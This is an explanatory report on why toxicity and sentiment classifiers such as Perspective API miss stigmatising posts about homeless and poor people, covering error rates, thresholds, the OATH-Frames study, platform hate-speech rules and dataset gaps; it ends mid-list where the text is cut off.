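# Why toxicity and sentiment classifiers misjudge harmful speech about homeless people and other marginalised groups

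## What do toxicity and sentiment classifiers measure, and how are their errors counted?

Toxicity and sentiment classifiers are programs that give a piece of text a numerical score. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find the text rude or abusive. A sentiment classifier estimates whether the text's emotional tone is positive or negative. News sites and social platforms use these scores to moderate comments, researchers use them to study online abuse, and AI developers use them to filter the text used to train language models.

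A toxicity classifier may well score "I am a gay man" as more toxic than the harmful stereotype "Most homeless people would rather beg than work." *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the best-known toxicity classifier, found in its own early tests that its system scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The likely reason is that a classifier learns which words and word combinations go with comments people have called toxic. "Gay" appears in many insults, so the word alone raises a score. The stereotype contains no slur, swear word or threat, and each of its words also appears in harmless comments.

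A false negative is a harmful text that the classifier labels harmless, and a false positive is a harmless text that it labels harmful.

### Perspective API and the services that remain

Jigsaw's classifier is called Perspective API. An API lets one program send requests to another; here, a website sends a comment and gets scores back. Jigsaw launched the service in February 2017 and tested it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Jigsaw (2021) announced that the service was handling 500 million requests a day. It is free and covers 18 languages.

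Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion. Besides this main score, Jigsaw's service scores comments for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language.

The Perspective service ends on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason and offers users no direct help in moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 papers that use or study Perspective, so a good part of what researchers know about classifier errors concerns a program they will no longer be able to query after the service ends.

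Several comparable services remain. OpenAI's free moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category, including hate and harassment. The "Toxic" category in Google Cloud's *Moderate text* uses the first half of Perspective's definition (rude, disrespectful, unreasonable) but omits the part about leaving a discussion. Amazon sells English-language toxicity detection as part of its Comprehend service, as described in AWS's *Trust and safety*. Amazon closed some other Comprehend features to new customers in 2026, but this did not affect toxicity detection, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates texts by severity. Developers who prefer to run a classifier themselves can use Detoxify, an open model trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, or Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which check a text against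 a policy that the user writes.

### How a toxicity classifier works

Toxicity classifiers are trained on labels that reflect the raters' own sense of rudeness. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews, documentation and published code to reconstruct how Jigsaw built Perspective. Crowd workers rated comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. The same workers also marked whether the comment was obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity, and Jigsaw used those answers to train Perspective's other attributes.

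Developers have few labelled examples of some kinds of harm. IBM Research had this problem when it built a detector for stigma, so the team prompted a language model to write sentences about stigmas that psychologists had catalogued, and people then labelled them (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*).

A model then learns from the labels. The early version of Perspective treated a comment as a bag of words, ignoring their order. The version that Rieder and Skop examined turned each word into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning, and used a neural network to link these numbers to the labels. In the finished model, certain words or combinations of words raise the score. *A New Generation of Perspective API* presents Jigsaw's later model, a single network for all languages that works on characters and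 needs no fixed vocabulary. In each design, the model learns where toxicity begins from the labelled examples. If the raters seldom saw or marked a certain kind of harm, the model has few examples to learn it from.

The finished model returns a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a test set that was half toxic and half harmless, so the scores match neither the share of annotators who would call a comment toxic nor the share of toxic comments in any real forum. They therefore reject the interpretation in Perspective's documentation, quoted in a user's question on GitHub, that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means eight in ten people would find the comment toxic.

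A score that is accurate on an evenly split test set can greatly overstate how likely a comment is to be toxic where toxic comments are rare. Suppose four in five test comments that score 0.8 are toxic, which is odds of 4:1. Since the test set starts at even odds, a score of 0.8 multiplies the odds by four. In a forum where 2 in 100 comments are toxic, that raises the odds from 2:98 to 8:98, so only about 7.5% of comments that score 0.8 are toxic.

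The score also doesn't measure how bad a text is. Google Cloud explains that its own service may score "The robot punched me" higher than "The robot slashed me up", although the slashing is more severe violence. A classifier can likewise have very high confidence that a mild insult is an insult. In Amazon's documentation, "You are so obtuse" scores 0.92 for insult and 0.72 for toxicity.

To turn the score into a decision, users of a classifier set a threshold above which they treat a text as toxic. Coral, a commenting system for news sites, initially set its customers' threshold at 0.8, according to its *Toxic Comments*. Researchers have often used 0.7. Each site chooses how to handle texts that score above the threshold. The Spanish newspaper El País warns commenters before they send a comment. The gaming platform FACEIT issues warnings and bans, which players can appeal to a human moderator.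 Other sites hide the comment or queue it for review. Large platforms use automated classifiers to decide what to leave up, take down or send to a human reviewer, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation because models always make some mistakes. But human review corrects some of these mistakes better than others. The New York Times used Perspective to approve the comments most likely to pass a manual check, and other sites publish low-scoring comments without any check. Under such a system, a moderator can approve a harmless comment that was held for review, but a calmly worded stereotype with a low score is published without review and stays up unless a reader reports it.

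### Sentiment classifiers

Developers can build a sentiment classifier in the same way. People label texts as positive, negative or neutral, and a model learns to predict the labels. In Google Cloud's *Analyzing Sentiment*, a score above zero means positive and a score below zero means negative. For example, "Enjoy your vacation!" gets 0.8. A second number, the magnitude, measures how strong the emotion is, whether positive or negative. Google's service can score the whole text or, separately, the people and things the text mentions.

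The scale has only one dimension, so anger and sadness both count as negative. Urban Interactive Studio's *Sentiment Analysis Values* explains this to users of a survey tool built on Google's service. A furious post about homeless people and a grieving post by a homeless person can therefore get the same score. A score for the whole text also doesn't show whom the feeling is directed at.

### Toxicity, negative sentiment, hate speech, stigma and dehumanisation

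People often use these five terms interchangeably. Each invented sentence in the table fits only one of them, on a strict reading.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion | "Best night of my life, watching you clowns lose!" |
| Negative sentiment | An unhappy emotional tone, whatever the subject | "The shelter was full again and I cried all night." |
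| Hate speech | An attack on people for belonging to a group, usually one on a list of protected characteristics | "With respect, I would ask the council to let no more Muslims settle here." |
| Stigma | Labelling, stereotyping, separating and devaluing people because of a trait or condition | "He seems nice, but he has lived in a shelter, so keep him away from the till." |
| Dehumanisation | Speaking of people as if they lacked human qualities | "The crew cleared the leaves, the cans and the homeless from the square." |

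The football taunt is rude but cheerful, and it is only about the fans of a losing team. The night outside the shelter is sad but not offensive. The petition to the council is polite, but it asks for people to be excluded because of their religion. The remark about the till is friendly in tone, but it devalues a man for having been homeless. The street-cleaning sentence lists homeless people with the rubbish without accusing them of anything.

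The strict reading is open to dispute. Keeping Muslims out of a town also separates people, which is part of stigma. A rater could fairly call any of the last three sentences "disrespectful" or "unreasonable", so Perspective's definition is broad enough to include them. Whether the classifier flags them depends on what the raters marked as toxic.

Companies also define categories of harmful speech differently. Achintalwar and colleagues illustrate stigma with a speaker who turned down a babysitter because of her facial scars. Microsoft's *Harm categories* includes personal appearance in its hate category, so the same remark could count as hate there. OpenAI's hate category covers race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste. It does not include scars or homelessness, and hateful content about a group outside the list counts as harassment.

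Microsoft's severity scale, which runs from 0 to 7, puts stereotypes at level 3, insults and slurs at level 4 and dehumanisation at level 5. A score for the likelihood of rudeness need not follow that order. If a toxicity classifier gives the street-cleaning sentence 0.05, it may be right by its own definition, since the sentence is not rude. In that case, anyone who takes the low score as a sign that the text is harmless is misreading it. When a study reports that a classifier "missed" a harmful post, what that means depends on which of the five things the researchers had asked people to look for.

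### Counting the errors

Once researchers have settled what counts as harmful and people have labelled a sample accordingly, they can compare the classifier's flags with the labels. Three measures do most of the work:

- The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier passes as harmless.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags as harmful.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right.

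These measures can differ widely for the same classifier. In an invented example, a forum receives 10,000 posts, of which 200 are stigmatising. The classifier has a false negative rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 3%. It catches 80 of the stigmatising posts and misses 120. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800 posts, or 294. Of its 374 flags, 80 are correct, so its precision is 21%.

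Even a 3% false positive rate produces many wrong flags when most posts are harmless. Overall accuracy is more misleading still. The system judges 9,586 of the 10,000 posts correctly, or 96%, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct on 98%.

Precision also depends on how common the harm is. Suppose the same classifier processes 10,000 posts of which 2,000 are stigmatising, as in a test collection that researchers have deliberately filled with harmful examples. With the same two error rates, it catches 800 stigmatising posts and wrongly flags 240 others, so its precision rises to 77% even though the classifier is no better. Precision on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform in an ordinary comment section.

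The overall false positive rate can also hide differences between groups of writers. Suppose that 400 of the 9,800 harmless posts mention the writer's own identity or housing situation, and that 100 of the 294 wrong flags are on those posts. The false positive rate is then 25% for those posts and about 2% for the rest, while the overall rate is still 3%.

### Moving the threshold

The forum could respond by changing the threshold. The next table uses the same 10,000 posts and invented classifier, and the threshold of 0.7 corresponds to the case above.

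| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 12% | 140 | 1,176 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 3% | 80 | 294 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 0.5% | 30 | 49 | 38% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches 60 more stigmatising posts but adds 882 wrong flags. Raising it to 0.9 leaves most of the harmless posts unflagged but misses 170 of the 200 stigmatising ones. The best setting depends on what a flag does, which the table doesn't show. Wrongly banning a writer does much more harm than sending a harmless post to a moderator, which takes some of the moderator's time.

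Researchers use the AUC, or area under the curve, to judge a classifier across all thresholds rather than at just one. The curve plots the share of harmful texts caught against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains that the area under it equals the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Joining the three settings in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.80, even though nearly four out of five flags at the middle setting are wrong.

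Users of an internal test platform found that IBM Research's detector for implicit hate flagged too much innocuous text. The team then let the detector abstain when both "hateful" and "harmless" were plausible labels for a text. Its performance on the remaining texts improved markedly, but someone still has to judge the ones it abstains on.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one to two in every ten removals before the change may have been mistakes, which would put precision at 80 to 90%. Meta raised its thresholds, switched off some error-prone systems, and reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Removals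 for hateful conduct also fell, from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Because Meta also relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025, we cannot tell from these totals how much of the drop came from the thresholds.

By the third quarter of 2025, Meta put its precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to figures quoted by Social Media Today. In the same statement, Meta said that wrong removals made up less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is much smaller because it divides the same mistakes by everything people posted, rather than by removals alone. Neither figure covers harmful posts that stayed up. Social Media Today adds that a company that removes much less will make fewer wrong removals anyway.

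Changing the threshold also doesn't change how the classifier ranks texts, so no threshold can flag a harmful text without flagging every harmless text that scores higher. Suppose the stereotype about begging scores 0.15 and "I am a gay man" scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.8 flags neither, 0.5 flags only the self-description, and 0.1 flags both, along with every other harmless post that scores above 0.1.

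## How do classifiers score hostile posts about people experiencing homelessness?

Many posts that demean homeless people are jokes about people who aren't homeless, such as a tweet saying that a celebrity or the user's own hair "looks homeless". In two studies, researchers sorted posts about homelessness by hand, and their categories show what a classifier would have to recognise.

### What people write about homelessness

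For *Analyzing U.S. Tweets for Stigma Against People Experiencing Homelessness*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected American tweets containing the word "homeless" from April to June 2013. They chose Twitter over a survey because people may hide their prejudices from an interviewer. Four coders sorted a random sample of 5,400 tweets into categories, nine of which describe stigma: asking for money, hygiene, looks, sexuality, violence, deviance, joking, jaded statements, and "bottom of the heap" (treating homeless people as the lowest rank in society).

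Some of these tweets are brutal, such as jokes about stabbing a homeless man or urinating on one to keep him warm. Others are mild in tone. In hundreds of tweets, users called someone's hair or appearance "homeless", and one user complained that a sandwich chain's bacon was homeless. Such tweets use "homeless" to mean "terrible" and don't refer to any homeless person. Kim and colleagues don't give totals for their categories and left the most offensive tweets out of the article, so their study shows the range of stigma better than how common each kind is.

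In the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *Homelessness and the Language of Stigma*, Chauhan and Foster (2025) collected 4,505 Twitter posts by UK users from 2019 to 2021 and added 916 sentences with phrases common in newspapers and the charity sector. They divided the sentences among 25 pairs of people who had experienced homelessness and asked them whether each one described homeless people negatively. Both members of a pair said yes for 943 of the 5,421 sentences, or 17%. The researchers then sorted these 943 by what they implied about homeless people.

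| What the sentence implied | Share |
|---|---|
| Low status | 25.4% |
| Poor appearance or hygiene | 18.3% |
| Deviant behaviour | 15.9% |
| Personal failings or bad choices | 15.9% |
| No clear difference from other people | 10.3% |
| Social or sexual undesirability | 8.0% |
| Substance use or addiction | 5.3% |
| Germs, disease or a lack of human qualities | 0.9% |

Less than 1% of the posts openly dehumanised homeless people, for example by calling them "vermin". The largest group, 27%, made a joke or a comparison between a homeless person and the writer or someone else. Another 23% recounted an interaction with a homeless person, and 21.5% mentioned homelessness while discussing something else, such as immigration.

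Some of the sentences are sympathetic. Chauhan and Foster include "homeless through no fault of their own" because it implies that other homeless people are to blame. They also object to jokes about looking homeless. Chauhan told Drink and Drugs News, in *Dehumanising language rife when discussing homelessness, say researchers*, that these jokes spread the false belief that all homeless people are unkempt.

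Many of these posts contain few signals that a classifier trained to find rude comments could use. But neither study ran such a classifier, so neither shows what scores the posts would get.

### The Perspective test in OATH-Frames

In *OATH-Frames*, Ranjit, Joshi and colleagues (2024) tested how classifiers score hostile posts about homeless people. The team of computer scientists and social work researchers at the University of Southern California collected 5 million Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 by searching for "homeless". Removing duplicates and non-English posts left 3.1 million.

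Four experts on homelessness read batches of 100 posts and discussed them until no new themes emerged. They settled on nine "frames", or ways of presenting the issue, called the OATH (Online Attitudes Towards Homelessness) frames.

| Frame | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Government critique | Criticism of governments, parties, laws and policies |
| Money and aid | How to spend money or distribute resources |
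| Societal critique | Criticism of social norms, hypocrisy or charity done for show |
| Solutions and interventions | Remedies, charitable acts and calls to action |
| Not in my backyard | Opposition to local projects, or to having homeless people nearby |
| Personal interaction | A story about meeting a homeless person |
| Media portrayal | Homeless people in the news or in fiction |
| Deserving or undeserving | Ranking homeless people against other groups, such as immigrants, when it comes to aid |
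| Harmful generalisation | A blanket statement that gives homeless people an undesirable trait |

The four experts and two people they had trained then labelled 4,100 relevant posts. A post could carry several frames, and 54% did. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa and averaged over all nine frames, was 0.46. This is moderate, since kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

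Ranjit and colleagues used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the expert-labelled posts. Most posts with the harmful generalisation label scored below 0.5, which they took as a sign of "a high false negative rate". In their example, which also scored below 0.5, the writer jokes that other people wear at home what she would wear to go out, while she dresses at home like a homeless drug addict who has been asleep forever.

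The joke that Perspective did not flag is typical of this kind of stigma. It resembles hundreds of tweets that Kim and colleagues found, and it combines two of the British categories, appearance and addiction.

### How large is the miss rate?

Ranjit and colleagues don't report the exact share of posts that scored below 0.5. "A majority" could be 51% or 95%.

They also chose a low threshold, which reduces the number of posts the classifier misses. ModsysML's *Google*, a setup guide for another moderation tool, reproduces Jigsaw's advice on thresholds. It recommends that social scientists studying harassment try 0.7 or 0.9, and that machine-learning researchers filtering data use 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. Raising the threshold cannot reduce misses, so Perspective would still miss more than half of the labelled posts at any of these settings.

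The effect of an underscored post depends on how the site uses the scores. The same guide describes a small platform that publishes everything below 0.9, and a large publisher whose moderators read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7. The small platform would publish a stereotype that scores 0.4 without review, while the large publisher's moderators would look at it closely.

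A classifier that gives these posts low scores may still distinguish them from other posts about homelessness. If harmful generalisations mostly score around 0.4 and other posts around 0.1, a lower threshold would find many of the harmful ones with few false positives. Ranjit and colleagues plotted scores for both groups but didn't report a false positive rate or an AUC, which would have measured how well the scores separate them.

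The sample also has gaps. A search for "homeless" misses posts that only use words like "bums" or "tramps", and those cruder posts may well get higher scores. The team tried a longer list of search terms, including "hobo" and "vagabond", but it brought in too much unrelated material. They also discarded posts in which people described their own homelessness, so their data can't show whether Perspective wrongly flags such posts.

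### What the harmful generalisation label contains

A miss rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it, and the experts often disagreed about which posts contained harmful generalisation. Ranjit and colleagues measured the experts' agreement on a shared set of 280 posts using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with recall (the share of posts with a given label that a person or model finds). The experts' F1 for harmful generalisation was 0.53. Their average recall was 0.54, so an expert typically found only about half of the posts that colleagues had given this label.

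By that standard, even a fellow expert has a miss rate of about 46%, so "more than half" is much weaker evidence against Perspective than it sounds, unless its actual rate is far above half.

With this much disagreement, the share of hostile posts that Perspective misses could vary widely. Suppose 100 posts have the label, 60 of them score below 0.5, and a second expert would confirm the label for 54. If all 46 unconfirmed posts score below 0.5, Perspective misses only 14 of the 54 confirmed posts, or 26%. If all the confirmed posts score below 0.5, it misses every one. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't determine the actual share from the published result.

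Under the experts' written guidelines, annotators were to use the harmful generalisation label both for posts that express prejudice against homeless people and for posts that call it out. A post defending homeless people against a stereotype gets two labels, harmful generalisation and solutions. For example, expert annotators gave both labels to a post in the paper whose writer argued that a mentally ill homeless person needs help rather than jail. A low toxicity score for a post like that is correct, but it would count as a false negative if the team plotted every post with the harmful generalisation label, as their description suggests.

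Researchers could fix this by leaving out posts that carry both labels. According to the guidelines, the writer is the one stereotyping when a post has the harmful generalisation label alone or with the personal interaction label. Researchers who wanted new Perspective scores would have to collect them soon, because Jigsaw is about to shut the tool down.

The label also covers many posts in which "homeless" is used to insult someone who isn't homeless. The post the paper uses to illustrate the definition tells another user they are "more confused than a homeless man in a house arrest" and asks them to leave. Another post says a random addict from a homeless shelter would be as coherent as some public figure. The guidelines also include "I'd rather be homeless than…" and any simile that gives homelessness a negative quality, such as a user's complaint that a company sold him the "homeless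 edition" of a product.

Posts like these can score high because of an insult unrelated to homelessness. If a writer tells a politician that California is full of homeless people, lunatics and murderers and then calls him a vile pig, the final insult alone could push the score up. Counting that as a success would overstate how well the classifier recognises stereotypes. So under this label, some harmless posts count as misses for Perspective, and some posts it caught only because of an unrelated insult count as hits. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

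### Is a low score an error?

Jigsaw built Perspective to detect rudeness, and the joke about dressing like a homeless addict isn't rude to anyone in the conversation. Most readers would scroll past it. A reader who lives in a shelter might feel differently, but probably few of the people who rated Jigsaw's training comments had that reader in mind.

A score of 0.2 could be reasonable for the joke under Jigsaw's definition. Perspective's separate "identity attack" score would have been a fairer test of whether it can find stereotypes, but Ranjit and colleagues report only the main toxicity score. Even on that test, a joke about one's own clothes isn't much of an attack.

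This defence works better for Jigsaw than for the people who use its scores. A researcher who uses the toxicity score to measure hostility towards homeless people, or a platform that relies on it to find hostile posts about them, will miss many of those posts, whatever the classifier was meant to do. Ranjit and colleagues' evidence supports that conclusion, but it isn't good enough to estimate how many posts are missed or to rank Perspective against another system.

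### The sentiment scores and a misread t-test

Ranjit and colleagues also ran the same posts through a sentiment classifier trained on tweets, which estimates the probability that a post is negative. They compared these probabilities for posts with and without the harmful generalisation label. They called the two distributions "significantly similar", citing an independent-samples t-test with p below .001, and concluded that sentiment classifiers can't represent this kind of harm.

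A t-test with a p-value below .001 is strong evidence that two groups' averages differ, not that they are similar. The test assumes that the averages are the same and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. A p-value below .001 means this would happen less than once in a thousand times. A large p-value wouldn't have shown similarity either, since the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

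Still, the conclusion may be right even though the test doesn't support it. With thousands of posts, a tiny difference is enough to produce a very small p-value. Suppose 1,000 posts have the label and 3,100 don't, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.3. A gap of 0.04 between the averages then gives a p-value below .001. But if the scores follow a bell curve, a random post with the label would get a more negative score than a random post without it only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

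So the claim of similarity can rest only on how much the two plotted distributions visibly overlap. The team could have tested it properly by reporting the AUC or by using an equivalence test, in which researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter and then test whether the real difference is smaller.

The overlap may well be large, because the posts without the label include complaints about governments, accounts of people dying on the street and arguments about foreign aid, which are often negative too.

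### What the expert frames added

If a general toxicity score misses these posts, one remedy is to train a model on the experts' own categories. Ranjit and colleagues trained Flan-T5-Large, an open language model that is small by current standards (770 million parameters), on posts labelled by experts. For some of these posts, OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed the frames and an expert checked them, which cut the average time per post from 187 seconds to 29.

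The table compares the results for harmful generalisation on the shared set of 280 posts.

| Who or what applied the label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, checked by an expert | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Flan-T5-Large, trained on the labels | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The F1 scores have margins of 0.05 to 0.07, so the differences between the rows could be noise. On a larger test set of 1,280 posts, the trained model reached 0.58, so it agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other. A model could hardly do much better, because the experts themselves disagree about the correct labels.

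GPT-4 had unusual trouble finding harmful generalisations. For seven of the nine frames, it found more than two thirds of the posts that experts had labelled, often because it applied the frame too freely. It found fewer than half of the "not in my backyard" posts and of the harmful generalisations, even though its instructions explicitly classed comparing scruffy clothes to "looking homeless" as harmful. The expert check raised precision for harmful generalisations but left recall at 0.48, which would be expected if the experts mostly removed wrong labels and seldom added missing ones.

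Ranjit and colleagues didn't calculate an F1 for Perspective on this label, so the trained model's 0.55 can't be compared directly with Perspective's low scores to show that the frames work better. The trained model also had the advantage of learning from the same experts whose labels were used to test it. It learned their quirks along with their expertise, including the rule that a post against a stereotype gets the same label as the stereotype.

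The frames have a clearer advantage for studying what people think. The team ran the trained model on 2.4 million posts. Among those that mention California, they compared the words that distinguish "solutions" posts from the rest with the words that distinguish positive posts from negative ones. The solutions posts stood out for "rent", "voucher", "healthcare", "abandon" and "bass". The last two refer to a programme in which Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass turned abandoned hotels into temporary shelters. The positive posts stood out for "great", "love", "new", "thank" and "help".

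A city official could learn something from the first list and almost nothing from the second. The comparison is a little unfair, since sentiment classifiers aren't designed to find policy proposals. "Solutions" posts aren't always kind, either. One consists entirely of a proposal to send the homeless to shelters and disturbed people to mental hospitals.

The frames also separated complaints that a sentiment score would lump together. When writers compared homeless people with Ukrainians, they mostly criticised the government or argued about money. Such posts peaked in December 2022, while Congress was considering $44.9 billion in aid for Ukraine. Comparisons with immigrants more often came with harmful generalisations and demands to keep people out of the neighbourhood. Harmful generalisations were also more common in posts about states where more homeless people live outdoors. Ranjit and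 colleagues suggest this is because residents there see homeless people more often. But the pattern is based on only nine states and Washington, DC, and on labels from a model, which often differ from the experts' labels.

### Criticism of shelters and spending

Someone who opposes a new shelter or thinks a city wastes money on homelessness is taking part in a political argument, and a platform that removed such posts as hateful would be taking sides. On this view, a good classifier should give a calm complaint about a shelter a low toxicity score, and a system that flagged every negative remark about homelessness would be worse than one that missed some stereotypes.

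This view is correct but incomplete, and the expert frames partly reflect it by including separate categories for criticism of governments and spending. The ten-city study *Not in My Backyard* (2025) likewise warns that a single toxicity or sentiment score would hide whether a community opposes shelters, blames homeless people or debates policy using evidence.

However, researchers disagree about how to distinguish politics from stigma. Kim and colleagues treat laws that keep homeless people out of an area as institutional stigma. Chauhan and Foster include a post whose writer sympathises with a man camping in a nearby park but adds that people find him intimidating. The OATH-Frames guidelines are narrower on one point, because a story about one homeless person doing something harmful counts as a harmful generalisation only if the writer extends it to homeless people as a whole. A classifier's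 miss rate would therefore depend on which study's definition was used, even if its scores stayed the same.

Real posts also mix criticism of government with stereotypes about homeless people. One writer asks why Denver is giving homeless people $12,000 each and whether the voters know about it, then describes the recipients as drug addicts and drunks. The experts gave this post four labels: harmful generalisation, money and aid, government critique and "not in my backyard". The question about public money is fair, but a platform that deletes the post because of the stereotype also deletes the question. A single score for the whole post doesn't help a moderator tell them apart.

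A sentence sometimes contains both a stereotype and a factual claim. One post says that a city has at least three shelters and that people "just have to stay sober" to use them. The experts considered this a harmful generalisation about substance use, but it could also be an accurate description of the shelters' rules, which a moderator would have to check with the shelters.

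## Do moderation rules and datasets cover homelessness and poverty at all?

The hate speech rules of the largest platforms don't mention homelessness or poverty, and the best-known toxicity datasets contain very few labelled examples of hostility towards poor people. Rules that would forbid a post comparing Muslims to rats can allow the same comparison about homeless people.

### Whom the platforms' rules protect

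A hate speech rule usually combines a set of banned attacks, such as comparing people to animals, with a list of protected characteristics, such as race or religion. A post breaks the rule only if it attacks people because of a characteristic on the list. Housing status, poverty and class don't appear in Meta's *Hateful conduct*, YouTube's *Hate speech policy* or the rules of X. They are also missing from the lists that TikTok and Reddit filed with California's attorney general for late 2023, Reddit's in its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*.

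| Platform | Characteristics on its list |
|---|---|
| Meta | Race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religion, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity, serious disease; age alongside another listed characteristic; immigration status for the most severe attacks only |
| YouTube | Age, caste, ethnicity, race, disability, immigration status, nationality, religion, sex, gender, sexual orientation, veteran status, victims of a major violent event and their relatives |
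| X | Race, ethnicity, national origin, caste, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, religion, age, disability, serious disease |
| TikTok (late 2023) | Race, ethnicity, tribe, caste, national origin, immigration status, religion, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, serious disease |
| Reddit (late 2023) | Race, colour, religion, national origin, ethnicity, immigration status, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, pregnancy, disability, victims of a major violent event and their families |

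TikTok's list may have changed since. The company announced new guidelines for 24 September 2026, according to TooLongDidntRead's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks edits to the rules.

Caste is the closest term to class in any of these lists, but people inherit their caste, so it doesn't cover someone who lost their flat last month. Reddit's rule leaves the most room for interpretation, because it bans hate based on "identity or vulnerability" and its list is "not limited to" the groups it names. A moderator there could count homeless people as a vulnerable group without any change to the rule.

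Some organisations do name poverty or housing. Discord's *Hateful Conduct Policy Explainer* lists housing status, socioeconomic status and source of income. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators of independent social networks, includes socioeconomic status in a sample rule that moderators can copy.

### What the general rules still catch

Rules against dehumanising comparisons usually cover only certain groups. Meta bans comparing people to insects, rats or viruses only if they belong to a listed group or are immigrants, and YouTube's ban on calling people pests or a disease also applies only to groups on its list.

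Rules on violence cover more people. X forbids threatening, inciting, glorifying or expressing a desire for violence against anyone. The jokes about stabbing a homeless man that Kim and colleagues found in 2013 could break that rule today.

Bullying rules mostly protect individuals. YouTube applies its harassment policy to "identifiable individuals". X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) is similar, but it also forbids urging others to harass "groups of people", which would cover a call to torment the residents of a homeless camp. TikTok's rules (TikTok, 2024) banned degrading or bullying statements in general terms.

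A user who films a man asleep in a doorway and mocks him may break a moderation rule, but a user who writes that homeless people would rather beg than work probably doesn't, because the sentence doesn't threaten anyone or single out an individual.

### Hostility to the poor on Twitter

The philosopher Adela Cortina coined the word "aporophobia" in the 1990s for "rejection, aversion, fear and contempt for the poor". In *Aporophobia*, Kiritchenko, Curto and colleagues (2023) looked for it in English tweets from late August to late November 2022. They collected 1.3 million tweets with terms such as "homeless", "poor people" or "on welfare", and 1.8 million with terms such as "rich kids" or "millionaires".

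They then scored each word by dividing its relative frequency in tweets about the poor by its relative frequency in tweets about the rich, and taking the base-2 logarithm of the result. The 100 highest scores ranged from 3.32 to 9.18, so each of these words was at least ten times as common in tweets about the poor as in tweets about the rich. The list includes "druggies", "crackheads", "feces", "schizophrenic" and "toothless". Other words come from the news of those months. "Favre", for instance, presumably refers to Brett Favre, the retired American football player involved in a scandal over misspent welfare money.

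The team also used software to group 600,000 sentences into 142 topics. Many were about encampments, free meals or taxes, but several portrayed poor people as addicts, drunks or criminals. A topic on drugs and mental illness contained 9,705 tweets, and one on crime contained 5,807. These figures don't measure how common hostility is, because many writers were reporting or opposing such views. In a topic about war, for example, one user complained that the military preys on poor people. The search also left out insults such as "scrounger" and "trailer trash", so the sample lacks some of the crudest hostility.

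### Where poor people appear in the datasets

Kiritchenko and colleagues searched nine widely used English toxicity datasets for texts about poor and homeless people. Eight of them hold about 571,000 texts, but the search found only 503 relevant ones, 118 of them labelled toxic. About half of the 118 came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, whose annotators recorded which group each text targets. Most of its examples are jokes from deliberately offensive Reddit forums. Dataset builders often find material by searching for words common in attacks based on gender, ethnicity or religion, and those searches seldom turn up contempt for the poor.

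Kiritchenko and colleagues didn't search datasets made solely for hate speech, because none of them counts poor people as a target. They attribute this omission to the law, which doesn't generally treat socioeconomic status as a protected characteristic. YouTube also says it based its protected groups on existing laws and expert advice. Other datasets built around particular targets typically cover groups such as women and immigrants. The only exception the researchers found is a dataset of patronising and condescending language, which includes poor people.

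The ninth dataset, Civil Comments, contains nearly two million comments from news sites. It includes everything posted through one commenting platform, without a keyword search. Of these comments, 19,140 mention poor people, and fewer than 5% of those are labelled toxic.

For part of Civil Comments, raters also marked which groups a comment mentioned. They had 24 identity labels to choose from:

- **Gender:** male, female, transgender, other
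- **Sexual orientation:** heterosexual, gay or lesbian, bisexual, other
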